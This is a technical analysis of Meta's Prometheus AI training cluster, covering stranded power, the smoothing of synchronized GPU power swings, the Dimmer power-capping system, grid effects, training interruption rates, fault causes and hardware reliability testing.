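1. The utility's power arrives, and transformers reduce its voltage.
2. A main switchboard, rated at about 3 megawatts, distributes it to smaller switchboards.
3. The smaller switchboards feed reactor power panels, each rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts.
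4. The panels feed the racks.

Every device in the power chain has its own limit. Meta deliberately lets the ratings at the lower levels add up to more than the level above can supply. For example, 20 panels could carry almost 4 megawatts between them, more than their main switchboard can. This gives Meta more choice about where to put racks, as long as the racks' combined power budgets stay within the switchboard's limit.

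Racks are large, indivisible loads, so they rarely fill that limit exactly. Suppose a panel feeds only Catalina racks and their cooling racks. A GPU rack with its two cooling racks needs about 51 kilowatts, so three such sets use 153 and leave 45, which is too little for a fourth. A smaller network or storage rack might fit, but only if Meta needs one there and can connect it.

Stranded power is power that a site has but can't use. Ardestani and colleagues estimated it by subtracting the planned power of the racks from the rating of the device that feeds them. The main switchboards had an average of about 160 kilowatts to spare. More than half had at least that much, but about eight of the 60 (13 percent) had less than 50 kilowatts. The panels had more room, with an average of 26 kilowatts each, so the main switchboards were the bottleneck.

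An average of 160 kilowatts is stranded at each main switchboard. That is about 5 percent of the switchboard's rating, and the stranded share is 5 to 10 percent according to the paper. Across 60 switchboards, the stranded power totals 9.6 megawatts, enough for about 5,000 more GPUs if it were all in one place.

Synchronized training makes the imbalance worse. Suppose two switchboards each feed 1,400 GPUs, and one has 50 kilowatts to spare while the other has 270. The first can give each of its GPUs only 36 more watts. Giving the second switchboard's GPUs more than that would do little to speed up a job that uses both, because they would have to wait for the slower GPUs. If all the GPUs get 36 more watts, 220 of the 320 spare kilowatts remain unused.

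These figures come from planned budgets, so they don't show how much power the racks left unused in operation. Some of the spare power is also a safety margin. Meta's measurements at one main switchboard during the first ten months of 2025 show that on hot days, cooling briefly needed more power than planned.

Meta can free some of the stranded power by moving support servers away from the fullest switchboards. Moving GPU racks would be much harder, because crews would have to re-lay their optical fiber and interrupt training. Meta could also change its scheduler, which currently assigns GPUs to jobs by their position in the network, regardless of which switchboard feeds them. If the scheduler used both, a job that didn't need the whole region could avoid the fullest switchboards and run at a higher power limit.

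## How is power use kept steady and safe during training?

In a synchronized training job, tens of thousands of GPUs pause at the same moments, so a site's power demand can drop by tens of megawatts and recover about a second later. Limiting each GPU's power doesn't prevent these swings. Meta has tested software that runs dummy arithmetic during the pauses to keep demand steady. A separate system, Dimmer, lowers the GPUs' power limits when a switchboard or panel comes close to overload.

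### Why demand rises and falls together

A GPU runs near its maximum power while it calculates. When it has to wait for gradients from other GPUs, its power can fall almost to the idle level. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows this pattern in measurements from racks of H100s during a large training job. Most jobs have some waiting at the end of each step, even when software overlaps communication with calculation. The GPUs also stop calculating when a job saves a checkpoint or recovers from a failure.

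In an ordinary data center, fluctuations in individual machines' power use average out. Suppose each of the 83,000 GPUs in Meta's region alternates between 900 and 300 watts, spending equal time at each. Their total draw stays within a few tenths of a megawatt of 50 if they switch independently, but jumps between 25 and 75 megawatts if they switch together.

Ardestani and colleagues found that GPUs reach peak power milliseconds apart, even in synchronized training. These offsets smooth the sharpest spikes in total power but have little effect on a swing that lasts a second.

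Power use changes more when a job starts or ends, because the GPUs go from idle to full power or back. According to ServerNews, Meta identified this as a problem at Prometheus in an October post. When tens of thousands of GPUs switch on or off at once, the surge can overload power equipment.

### What the swings can damage

Some of the harm happens inside the data center. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and power grids together, warns of thermal and electrical stress on transformers and power electronics. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (The Star, 2026) reports that batteries, generators and cooling systems are malfunctioning or wearing out far sooner than expected.

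The grid outside the data center has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use. If demand suddenly drops, the turbines receive more energy than the generators can pass on, so they spin faster and the grid's frequency rises. A sudden increase in demand slows them. Power plants correct for this, but they can take between one and 90 minutes to respond fully to a large change, according to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

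The rhythm of the swings can matter more than their size. A child on a playground swing goes higher with each small push if the pushes come at the right moments, and parts of a power system also have natural rhythms. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges:

| Cycles per second | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Strong regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
| 1 to 2.5 | Generators in the same plant or in nearby plants |
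| About 7 to over 100 | The shafts that connect turbines to generators |

Most of the fluctuation in the paper's H100 recording was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, which covers much of the first range and all of the second. The paper also warns about turbine shafts, although by its figures they respond to higher frequencies. But an abrupt on-off pattern also contains weaker oscillations at higher frequencies. If GPUs switched on for half of every second and off for the other half, the oscillation at seven cycles per second would be a seventh as strong as the main one. So the danger to shafts is real but probably smaller than the danger of slow oscillations across the grid.

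A power plant in Florida set off such an oscillation in January 2019. One faulty generating unit caused power swings of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when operators took the unit out of service, though there was no serious disruption. Prometheus could produce swings of a similar size. If a third of the 471 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for its computers rose and fell together, the swing would be 157 megawatts, assuming the whole cluster ran one synchronized job with nothing to smooth its power use.

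*From Barrier to Bridge* recounts how about 1.5 gigawatts of data center load in Northern Virginia disconnected within seconds in July 2024. The equipment was sensitive to voltage, and there is no indication that a training job was responsible. But a large synchronized job could also remove a lot of demand instantly if it crashed.

Prometheus's off-grid buildings may be more exposed to power swings than those on the grid. PJM's network can spread a disturbance across thousands of generators, while Socrates South supplies 200 megawatts to its buildings alone. A 50-megawatt swing would be a quarter of its output. The plant's batteries, which Cleanview estimates at 86 megawatts, could absorb a swing of that size if their controls reacted fast enough. This may be one reason the plant has so many batteries.

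Utilities can set limits on how fast a customer's demand changes, how far it fluctuates, and how much of the fluctuation falls within certain frequencies. Meta has not published the limits that apply to Prometheus.

### Meta's software smoother

The simplest way to remove a dip in power use is to give the GPUs other work. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* describes an earlier version of this method, which engineers switched on with the command "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1". PyTorch is the software that Meta and many other companies use to build and train neural networks.

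Meta considered three ways to control the dummy work. The training program could start it at the beginning of each pause, but that would have required extensive changes to PyTorch. A monitoring system could start it when power fell, but Meta's meters were too slow. The engineers therefore chose a small program that runs all the time and gets out of the way when the GPU has real work:

1. The program sends a continuous stream of multiplications to the GPU's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in training.
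2. It uses only data in the registers, the tiny stores next to those circuits. It therefore takes up no space in the GPU's main memory or cache.
3. It times its own instructions. If the training job is using the same circuits, the instructions have to wait and take longer.
4. When the delay passes a preset threshold, the program leaves that part of the GPU to the training job. A GPU has many such parts, called streaming multiprocessors, and the program makes the decision separately for each.

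The dummy work can draw nearly 800 watts per GB200, enough to fill most of a deep dip in power use. Ardestani and colleagues report that it eliminated the training pulses on a region-scale cluster and slowed applications by less than 3 percent. Users turn it on with a single setting. The paper doesn't say whether every large job at the site now uses it.

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program, which also uses delay to detect real work but measures the delay with a separate, almost empty task instead of the dummy work itself. In Oracle's example, the program sends 100 of these probes and waits at most 25 millionths of a second for each, so it gets a new reading at least every 2.5 milliseconds. Detecting a change takes about two readings, or 5 milliseconds. That is short compared with a pause of a few tenths of a second, so both companies can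 plausibly fill most of a dip in power use without delaying real work for long.

Delay is only a proxy for power. Oracle notes that two busy GPUs can draw very different amounts of power, depending on their clock speeds and the calculations they run, so it checks the results with slower, direct power measurements.

### Is the wasted electricity worth it?

Meta hasn't published how much electricity its smoother uses. If, for example, the dummy work added 500 watts to each GPU a tenth of the time, it would average 50 watts per GPU. That would be about 4 megawatts for 83,000 GPUs and 50 megawatts for a million. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the 50 megawatts would cost $26 million a year. SemiAnalysis likewise puts the cost for a gigawatt-scale site in the tens of millions of dollars.

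The dummy work runs mostly when the real work is using less than its share of the power, so it doesn't force Meta to install fewer GPUs. But it adds to the electricity bill and, where gas plants supply the power, to emissions.

The slowdown probably costs more than the electricity. A 3 percent loss on 83,000 GPUs is like leaving about 2,500 idle. At Cleanview's estimate of $60,000 per chip, those would be worth $150 million, or $30 million a year over a five-year life. Four megawatts of electricity cost about $2 million a year. The true slowdown may be well below 3 percent, but even a half-percent slowdown would cost more than that.

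#### Other software and GPU settings

Choukse and colleagues tested their own program, Firefly, which also fills dips in power use with matrix multiplications. It slowed training by less than 5 percent and occupied a considerable number of CPU cores, because it had to check each GPU's activity every millisecond. A crash in the dummy work could also bring down the training job. Meta's program avoids the constant monitoring by timing its own instructions. It is not established whether a fault in Meta's program could also spread to the training job.

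The GB200 has a built-in alternative that lets operators set a minimum power level. The chip burns extra electricity whenever its work would use less. Operators can also limit how quickly each GPU's power rises at the start of a job and falls at the end. Neither control needs cooperation from the people running the job, and the chip reacts almost immediately.

However, when Choukse and colleagues used their H100 recording to simulate a minimum power draw of 90 percent of the GPU's rated power, the job consumed 10.5 percent more energy. The minimum can't be set any higher, and brief peaks can reach 110 percent of the rating, so the GPU's power draw can still vary by a fifth of its rated power. That would exceed the limit of a utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to fluctuate by only 10 megawatts.

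The feature also wears out, and the chip has a counter that tracks its remaining life. Oracle says the feature lasts one to two years, depending on use, and rules it out as a long-term solution. Choukse and colleagues call its expected lifetime reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, but say only real use will show how long it lasts. Smoothing power with ordinary software doesn't have this limit, which may have made it more attractive to Meta.

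#### Storing energy instead of burning it

Energy storage can charge during the pauses and discharge during the calculations. It wastes little energy, doesn't slow training and can reduce the site's peak demand for power. Choukse and colleagues favor putting it in the racks. Batteries at the edge of the site protect the grid but leave the transformers and switchboards inside exposed to every swing.

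Nvidia added energy storage to the power supplies of GB300 racks. Capacitors, which store electric charge and can release it quickly, fill about half of each power supply and hold 65 joules per GPU. In Nvidia's test with a language model, they reduced peak demand by 30 percent. When a job starts, the system raises the GPUs' power limits gradually. If the job ends suddenly, the GPUs keep burning power for a while and then taper off.

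If a GPU alternates between 1,200 and 600 watts for equal lengths of time, the capacitors have to supply 300 watts during each high-power phase to keep the rack's demand at the average of 900 watts per GPU. Their 65 joules per GPU last 0.22 seconds at that rate, so they can fully smooth a swing that repeats at least 2.3 times per second. Much of the fluctuation that Choukse and colleagues recorded was slower than that. A two-second cycle would require 300 joules per GPU.

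Larger batteries can cover slower swings in power, but they also have limits. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type of grid battery compensates for only 40 to 60 percent of the fluctuations, depending on grid conditions. It adds that the backup batteries in a typical data center hold only a few minutes of power and are not meant for repeated smoothing.

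Operators can also avoid some swings by starting jobs at slightly different times. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying each new job by a few seconds so that its power peaks coincide with the dips of other jobs. If two equal jobs each have a two-second cycle, starting one of them a second after the other would cancel most of the combined swing. The delay hardly matters for a job that lasts hours, but this method can't help when a single pre-training job occupies most of the cluster, which is the case that worries Meta most.

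Choukse and colleagues recommend using storage in the racks for the repeated swings, and software or GPU settings for the beginning and end of a job or when the storage runs out. That seems the best plan for the newer parts of Prometheus, which have GB300s. For the GB200s, Meta's smoother has the advantage of needing no new equipment. Nvidia has said it will also offer the new power supplies for its GB200 system, but it is not established whether they fit Meta's modified racks.

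### Correcting the meters and raising the limit

To run close to its power budget, Meta has to know how much power each rack uses. A meter in every rack's power supply reports average power over one second, and Meta's monitoring system collects these readings every few seconds.

Ardestani and colleagues checked the rack meters' readings by connecting an oscilloscope, which records rapid electrical changes, directly to a rack's power input. They also compared the total of the readings from all the racks on a power panel with the reading from the panel's own sensor. The rack meters read too high in both tests. The likely reasons are differences in averaging and a deliberate safety margin, since a meter that reads too low could lead an operator to overload a circuit.

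The two more accurate instruments couldn't replace the rack meters, because an oscilloscope is too cumbersome to install on thousands of racks and a panel sensor can't measure racks individually. Meta therefore looked for a way to correct the rack meters' readings. The highest reading in each minute was well above the panel sensor's value, but the 70th percentile matched it closely. The meters take a reading every three seconds, or 20 a minute, so the 70th percentile is roughly the 14th lowest.

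This correction is a rule of thumb that works because of how the readings are distributed, so Meta may need a different percentile for a workload that fluctuates differently. A slight error would not be dangerous, because circuit breakers respond to sustained overloads rather than brief spikes. A power panel can tolerate a 10 percent overload for 17 minutes, but a 40 percent overload trips it in one minute. Main switchboards tolerate less and may trip after a minute at 15 percent.

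Meta then ran a benchmark language model on a GB200 rack to see whether the planned limit of 960 watts per GPU was too low. At 1,020 watts per GPU, the 70th percentile of the power readings was close to the rack's power budget, so Meta adopted 1,020 watts as the limit. The higher limit made training 2 to 3 percent faster on the expected workloads.

The gain is modest for a 6 percent higher limit, but it required no new hardware and equals the output of about 1,700 to 2,500 additional GPUs. The benchmark was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every fragment of text. Meta had planned the region around mixture-of-experts models, which may draw a different amount of power at the same limit. The smoother could also change the result, because it raises a rack's power use during the pauses.

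### How Dimmer prevents overloads

Even with accurate meters, demand can exceed what a panel or switchboard can carry, for instance when cooling equipment needs more power on a hot day. Older power-capping systems respond with sharp cuts or stop some programs altogether, which can interrupt a training job. Dimmer makes smaller cuts earlier:

1. It records the power passing through each panel or switchboard every second.
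2. It averages the last seven seconds, so that a brief spike doesn't trigger a cut.
3. If the average reaches about 97 percent of the device's limit, it calculates how much power to save.
4. It sorts the servers supplied by that device by the priority of their jobs, which depends mainly on job size. Servers running small jobs come first.
5. It lowers the power limits of all the GPUs in the first group. If they can't save enough without going below a minimum setting, it moves on to the next group.
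6. When a timer runs out and the device is no longer overloaded, it restores the normal limits.

The published description is inconsistent about the first step. Dimmer's records are one second apart, but the description also says that the system collecting the measurements reads critical equipment "as frequently as every 3 seconds". Some of Dimmer's records may therefore repeat an old value, and a seven-second average could contain only two or three new readings.

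Dimmer should still be fast enough. A main switchboard can carry 20 percent more than its limit for about 45 seconds, or twice its limit for about 30. If its load jumps from 90 to 120 percent of the limit and readings are taken every second, the seven-second average passes 97 percent after about two seconds. Readings usually arrive within about a second, though a few take up to 4.5, and the servers apply their new limits in less than a second. Even if Dimmer had to wait for the whole seven-second window to fill, it would act in about 13 seconds.

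Dimmer itself could also fail, so it sends every server a regular signal, called a heartbeat. If the signal stops, the server switches to a preset limit that is safe for the whole site. This protection is essential because Meta uses Dimmer for everyday adjustments, not only in emergencies.

#### Why small cuts are better than deep ones

Suppose a synchronized job has 1,000 GPUs running at 1,000 watts each, and Dimmer needs to save 10 kilowatts. It could cut every GPU by 10 watts or cut 100 of them by 100 watts each. In Meta's simulation, going from 1,000 to 900 watts reduced a GPU's output by about 7 percent, so a 10-watt cut should reduce it by about 0.7 percent.

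If Dimmer makes the small cut everywhere, the whole job slows by 0.7 percent, but if it makes the deep cut, the job slows by 7 percent because 900 GPUs have to wait for the 100 that were cut. More generally, to save *P* watts, Dimmer can take *P/N* from each of the job's *N* GPUs or *P/Q* from each GPU in a smaller group of *Q*. The job runs only as fast as its slowest GPU, so spreading the cut across all *N* slows it least.

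The waiting GPUs also use less power, so the deep cut saves more electricity than Dimmer needed. The extra saving is of little use because it comes from slowing the job by 7 percent.

Spreading the cut evenly isn't always possible. An overloaded switchboard might supply only 1,400 of the 83,000 GPUs in a region-wide job, and lowering the power limits of GPUs on other switchboards would not directly relieve it. Slowing those 1,400 by 1 percent would slow the entire job by 1 percent, a loss equivalent to 830 GPUs. If they were running a job of their own, the loss would equal only 14. Dimmer therefore cuts small jobs first, but it can't do this when the large job occupies every GPU on the switchboard.

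#### The test

Ardestani and colleagues tested Dimmer by setting a device's power limit 22 percent below normal. At the same moment, they started a demanding, high-priority job on some of the servers on one power panel and ran it for a minute. Other jobs continued on the same equipment.

Dimmer lowered the GPUs running low-priority jobs to their minimum power limit, and the average power of those servers fell by about 7 percent. The GPUs stayed at that limit for six minutes after the demanding job ended. Dimmer then returned them to 1,020 watts.

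The test shows that Dimmer can detect an overload, choose the right servers and restore them afterward. It is weaker evidence that Dimmer can prevent a breaker from tripping, because the published results cover the low-priority servers and not the total load on the device. Because of the six-minute delay, a one-minute surge slowed the other jobs for about seven minutes. A shorter delay would recover some of the lost output but might make the limits rise and fall repeatedly if surges came close together.

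### How much Meta gained

Dimmer works by cutting power, but it can still increase the site's output. With a reliable way to make cuts, Meta doesn't need to leave as much power unused in case of a surge. Ardestani and colleagues compare the region with one whose GPUs all run at 1,200 watts:

| Change | Increase in total training output |
|---|---|
| Planning for more GPUs at 960 watts each | about 10% |
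| Raising the limit to 1,020 watts after measurements | about 2% |
| Using spare power with Dimmer | about 2% |

Together these three gains come to about 14 percent. The evidence for the first is mostly simulation, while the second follows from tests on installed racks. For the third, Ardestani and colleagues don't describe a measurement or say how far above 1,020 watts Dimmer lets the GPUs run. The total also excludes any slowdown from the smoother. If a job slowed by the full 3 percent, the combined gain would fall to about 11 percent.

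## How often is training interrupted, and why?

Lee and colleagues report that the Muse Wonder training runs were interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours. Firmware fixes and other repairs have since raised that figure above 54,000. This is close to what Meta achieved with H100s on Llama 3 but well short of its best H100 run, although each newer GPU does much more work between interruptions. Hardware causes most interruptions in Meta's published records, and the 72-GPU NVLink domains in Prometheus add many more connections that can fail.

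### Measuring interruptions

An interruption is any event that stops a training job and sends it back to its last checkpoint. As ServerNews points out, this doesn't have to involve a broken GPU. The mean time between interruptions, or MTBI, is an average over all the GPUs:

*MTBI = total GPU-hours ÷ number of interruptions*

Some of Meta's figures instead give the number of interruptions per day for every 8,000 GPUs. Since 8,000 GPUs run for 192,000 GPU-hours a day, the two measures convert easily:

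*MTBI = 192,000 ÷ daily interruptions per 8,000 GPUs*

An MTBI of 47,000 GPU-hours means a single GPU would run for more than five years between interruptions. A synchronized job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes. With a million GPUs it would stop every three minutes, or every six if Meta reached its goal of 100,000 GPU-hours.

Goodput measures how much these stops cost. Rabinovitsj, in *Resilient AI*, gives Meta's formula for what he calls effective training time:

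*effective training time = 1 − (restart time + lost progress) ÷ total time*

Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, describes a hypothetical job that fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. Each failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average, and finding the fault and restarting takes perhaps another 15. The job therefore loses 30 minutes of every three hours, and its goodput is about 83 percent.

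Lee and colleagues report that Muse Wonder's training had goodput of more than 85 percent in pre-training and more than 90 percent in reinforcement learning. Meta hasn't published how many GPUs each job used. If the pre-training job used 100,000, it could lose only about four minutes per interruption and still reach 85 percent, compared with about 17 minutes if it used 25,000.

Companies define goodput differently. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 77 percent goodput for a pre-training run on 6,144 GB300s, counting only time spent on steps that the final model retains. This figure ignores the slowdown after each restart, when training took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90 percent of its normal efficiency. Meta may use a stricter definition, since Lee and colleagues write that a fault on one host can lower goodput by slowing a job as well as by stopping it. Google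 Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* defines goodput as useful work per unit of time, which is a rate rather than a percentage.

### Meta's figures for Prometheus

The daily counts in the first two rows below come from ServerNews, and the MTBI figures in the next two come from Lee and colleagues. The other values in those rows are calculated from these. Meta has published its goal as both a daily count and an MTBI.

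| | Interruptions per day for every 8,000 GPUs | MTBI in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the first phase | about 1,000 | about 190 |
| About a year later | about 11 | about 17,500 |
| Muse Wonder training | about 4.1 | about 47,000 |
| After further repairs | under 3.6 | over 54,000 |
| Goal | 2 | 100,000 |

The 1,000 interruptions a day in the first row can't come from one large training job, because a job on 8,000 GPUs would stop every 86 seconds and barely have time to restart. The figure makes more sense for many small jobs or tests. If 111 jobs each used one NVLink domain, each job would stop about nine times a day, which is bad but workable.

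New hardware also tends to fail more. Meta (2024), describing its earlier clusters, noted that faulty network cables show up most often early in a server's life. *SIGMA* (2025) reports a similar improvement on another company's new AI chips, where the longest job without a failure on 1,440 to 2,048 chips went from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July. So the 99 percent reduction that Meta reports at Prometheus probably reflects repairs, the removal of defective parts, and a very high initial failure rate.

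#### Why the figures disagree

Eleven interruptions a day and an MTBI of 47,000 GPU-hours differ by a factor of 2.7, so they can't both describe the same machines and jobs over the same period. Meta's two goals are consistent with each other, since two interruptions a day works out to an MTBI of 96,000 GPU-hours. That suggests Meta uses the same basic measure for both.

One possible explanation is that Meta recorded the 11 before the Muse Wonder runs and reliability improved in between. However, Epoch AI estimates that the first building started operating in September 2025, and by September 2026 Meta must have been close to finishing Muse Wonder or already done. The explanation therefore works only if Meta began counting before the building started operating, perhaps on test hardware.

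The figures could also cover different machines, which seems the most likely explanation. A count for the whole cluster would include newly installed racks and experimental software, while Meta would presumably choose its most reliable machines for an important training run.

A third possibility is that Meta's MTBI leaves out faults that didn't stop the whole run. Lee and colleagues give one figure for pre-training and reinforcement learning combined. In reinforcement learning, a GPU that generates attempts can fail without stopping the trainer, the GPUs that update the model. Reflection's run used about 80 percent of its resources to generate attempts, and only about 16 percent of failures affected the trainer. If Meta's jobs behaved the same way and reinforcement learning used three quarters of the GPU-hours, this alone could explain the gap.

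It is not known which explanation is right. The MTBI is the better figure for now because it comes directly from Meta's engineers and refers to named training runs, whereas ServerNews took the daily counts from an article in The Register.

### Has Blackwell only caught up with older hardware?

The table converts records from other training runs to the same units. Its daily rates are again for every 8,000 GPUs.

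| Run or cluster | GPUs | Interruptions per day | MTBI in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT-175B | 992 A100s | 14 | 14,000 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 3.8 | 51,000 |
| Meta's later recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 83,000 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger job | about 100,000 | 6.4 | 30,000 |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 B200s | 4.9 | 39,000 |
| Reflection's pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | 6.6 | 29,000 |
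| Muse Wonder | not published | 4.1 | 47,000 |

The OPT-175B row comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which reports a restart every 14 hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and 47 that Meta planned, such as firmware upgrades. Including the planned ones lowers the MTBI from 51,000 to 46,000. Lee and colleagues don't say whether their figure includes planned stops, so Muse Wonder was either slightly less reliable than Llama 3 or about the same. The later figure of 54,000 is better than both Llama 3 figures.

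Meta did considerably better on the 32,000-GPU job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At eight GPUs per server, the usual number for an H100 system, 1,000 servers hold 8,000 GPUs, which is probably why Meta still counts interruptions per 8,000 GPUs. The goal for Prometheus, two interruptions a day, would be only slightly better than Meta's best result on older hardware.

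Salpekar and colleagues also expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. If each GPU failed as often as in the 32,000-GPU job, there would be a failure every 50 minutes. They describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another, and don't explain why the rate per GPU should be so much higher. Newer machines or a broader definition of failure could explain the difference. The rate per GPU on one cluster may not hold on a larger one.

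The other two Blackwell records suggest that Meta is doing reasonably well with this generation. Reflection needed 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of training, an MTBI about 40 percent below Muse Wonder's. Its engineers found that how often training was interrupted depended more on the cluster than on their training software. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, a company that makes software for managing AI clusters, reports 17 failures in 55 days. With so few failures, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 24,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours between failures, and some of them may not have stopped a job.

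Per GPU-hour, Blackwell is again about as reliable as Llama 3's H100s, but less reliable than the GPUs in the 32,000-GPU job. In Meta's planning figures, however, a GB200 does 2.4 times as much pre-training work as an H100, so 54,000 GB200-hours are worth about 130,000 H100-hours. By that measure, Prometheus gets about 2.5 times as much done between interruptions as the Llama 3 cluster and 1.6 times as much as the 32,000-GPU job. This comparison is rough because the 2.4 is a projection and Prometheus also has GB300s.

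It isn't unusual for a new generation of hardware to be less reliable in some respect. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a study in which A100s went 3.2 times as long between memory errors, on average, as the newer H100s. Meta's H100 jobs still reached a much higher MTBI than OPT-175B had on A100s, so better repairs, software and testing can outweigh a less reliable component.

### What stops a job

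Meta hasn't published a breakdown of the interruptions at Prometheus. The best evidence comes from Meta's two large H100-era training jobs, where hardware caused about 78 percent of interruptions. The next table lists the main causes, with interruptions per million GPU-hours in brackets.

| Cause | Llama 3 | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, other than memory | 148 (7.0) | 50 (0.9) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (3.4) | 155 (2.7) |
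| PCIe devices | not listed | 122 (2.2) |
| Software bugs | 54 (2.5) | 48 (0.8) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (1.6) | 36 (0.6) |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 (1.5) | 42 (0.7) |
| Silent data corruption and numerical errors | 6 (0.3) | 37 (0.7) |
| All causes, including those not shown | 419 (19.7) | 678 (12.0) |

The rates for the second job again assume eight GPUs per server. The Llama 3 paper lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1 percent of interruptions, but 148 out of 419 is 35 percent. Correcting this raises the share caused by all GPU problems, including memory, from the published 58.7 percent to 64 percent.

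Interruptions from faulty GPUs fell the most, with the second job's rate per GPU-hour about an eighth of the first's. Salpekar and colleagues credit work on specific faults and a policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs. Interruptions from PCIe devices, the components connected to a server's internal data links, became more frequent. Some of these failures came from a firmware bug that prevented storage drives from writing any more data, and others from GPUs reporting errors.

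#### Memory errors

GPU memory became the most common cause of interruptions in the second job, mainly because other causes had become rarer. Memory errors per GPU-hour also fell, by about a fifth.

Each GPU has stacks of memory chips beside its processor, and occasionally a stored bit flips between 0 and 1. The hardware stores check bits with the data so it can correct small errors while the job continues. If too many bits are wrong, it can detect the damage but not repair it, and the job usually has to stop. Meta (2024) tracked which servers had repeated uncorrectable errors and returned parts to the vendor when the error rate passed the vendor's threshold.

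#### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a processor produces a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In synchronized training, the wrong number can enter the gradient average and spread to every copy of the model.

The 37 numerical interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job came from seven hosts, but each took several hours to several days to find. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues worked out which server held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

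Meta now has a more systematic test:

1. A server trains a model for a fixed number of steps, with settings that make every calculation exactly repeatable.
2. It runs the same training again with the same data.
3. Software compares the saved models. On a healthy server they are identical, so any difference points to a hardware fault.

The test has to turn off some of the faster calculation methods because they can give slightly different results each time. This makes it better suited to checking suspect servers than to everyday training. It could also miss an intermittent fault that doesn't occur while the test is running.

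#### Power failures

Several power failures made Reflection's entire GPU fleet unusable, and most of the individual servers that crashed without warning had power faults too. Meta hasn't reported how often power problems occur at Prometheus. The risk could be larger in the tents because they have limited backup power.

### Why NVLink causes trouble

Keeping 72 GPUs connected by NVLink was one of Meta's hardest reliability problems, according to ServerNews. There are many more links than in the eight-GPU H100 servers, and they are longer.

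Meta reports more than 600,000 NVLink connections. At 18 per GPU, that would be enough for only about 33,000 GPUs, so the figure probably covers one part of the cluster or one job. Even if each connection failed only once a century on average, one of the 600,000 would fail about every hour and a half.

These links carry data so fast that a slightly weak signal can cause errors. The chips at each end then have to re-establish the connection. ServerNews reports that even a small drop in signal quality led to frequent recoveries. A brief recovery may only delay the job, but a link that doesn't recover can stop it.

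The way GPUs use NVLink also makes faults hard to diagnose. A program can read another GPU's memory over NVLink much as it reads its own. According to the Llama 3 paper, if the link fails, the program may wait for data that never arrives, often without returning a clear error code. Meta therefore made its communication software detect these stalls and end the job after a time limit.

Switch chips can fail as well as cables, and their failures caused most of the NVLink faults in Reflection's GB300 racks. If the same is true of Catalina, Meta's design has a disadvantage, because it has twice as many switch chips as Nvidia's. But the 72-GPU domain can't be the whole explanation, because NVLink errors were also the most common named fault in Lablup's cluster, where each B200 server has only eight GPUs. They accounted for five of that cluster's 17 failures.

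### Finding weak parts before and during training

Meta stress-tests complete racks, a step the industry calls L11 testing. This matters for NVLink because most of a domain's connections don't exist until technicians have assembled and cabled the rack. A marginal cable might also pass a quick check and fail only when all the GPUs are hot and exchanging data at full speed.

Neither ServerNews nor Lee and colleagues say how long Meta's tests last. Reflection requires each new or repaired server to pass a 2- to 2.5-hour stress test of its GPUs, CPUs and connections, and it also runs rack-level tests on GB300 clusters. Longer tests would catch more intermittent faults but would keep expensive GPUs out of use for longer.

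Once a rack is in service, Meta continuously collects data on the state of its links, which can reveal a worsening connection before it fails. Such data doesn't reliably predict every failure, though. Lablup's analysts searched 751 measurements for warning signs before ten GPU failures and found that no single measurement stood out consistently across the different kinds of fault.

Finding the machine responsible for a fault can be difficult too, since the others soon stop as well. Salpekar and colleagues describe a tool that collects communication records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and follows the chain of waiting:

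1. It finds the data exchange that is holding up the whole job.
2. Within that exchange, it checks which GPUs have joined and which are making progress.
3. It traces who is waiting for whom until it reaches a GPU that is holding up the others.

The tool can also find a slow GPU, or straggler. The straggler joins each exchange last, so it spends the least time waiting for the others. A GPU with unusually short exchange times is therefore probably the straggler.

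Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 faults that made jobs hang. It identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases and narrowed the search to a small group in the rest. The test jobs used only hundreds of GPUs, but the tool can analyze a job on 32,000 GPUs in under five seconds.

Removing a few bad machines can help a lot. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a large job. Some of them still worked but had become slow. MTBI doesn't capture slow servers, which can waste time on every GPU without causing an interruption.

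### Updating firmware on 100,000 GPUs

Engineers can prevent some hardware faults without replacing parts by changing firmware, the software built into a device, which controls things like how a link recovers from errors. Lee and colleagues list firmware fixes among the changes that raised MTBI from 47,000 to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. On 100,000 GPUs, that reduces interruptions from about 51 a day to about 44.

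Meta says it can update the firmware on more than 100,000 GPUs within hours. By contrast, Vashishtha, a release engineer, says his team takes two weeks to update its whole fleet of AI chips. They start with a small group of machines, leave the largest groups until last, and never update two zones in a region on the same day.

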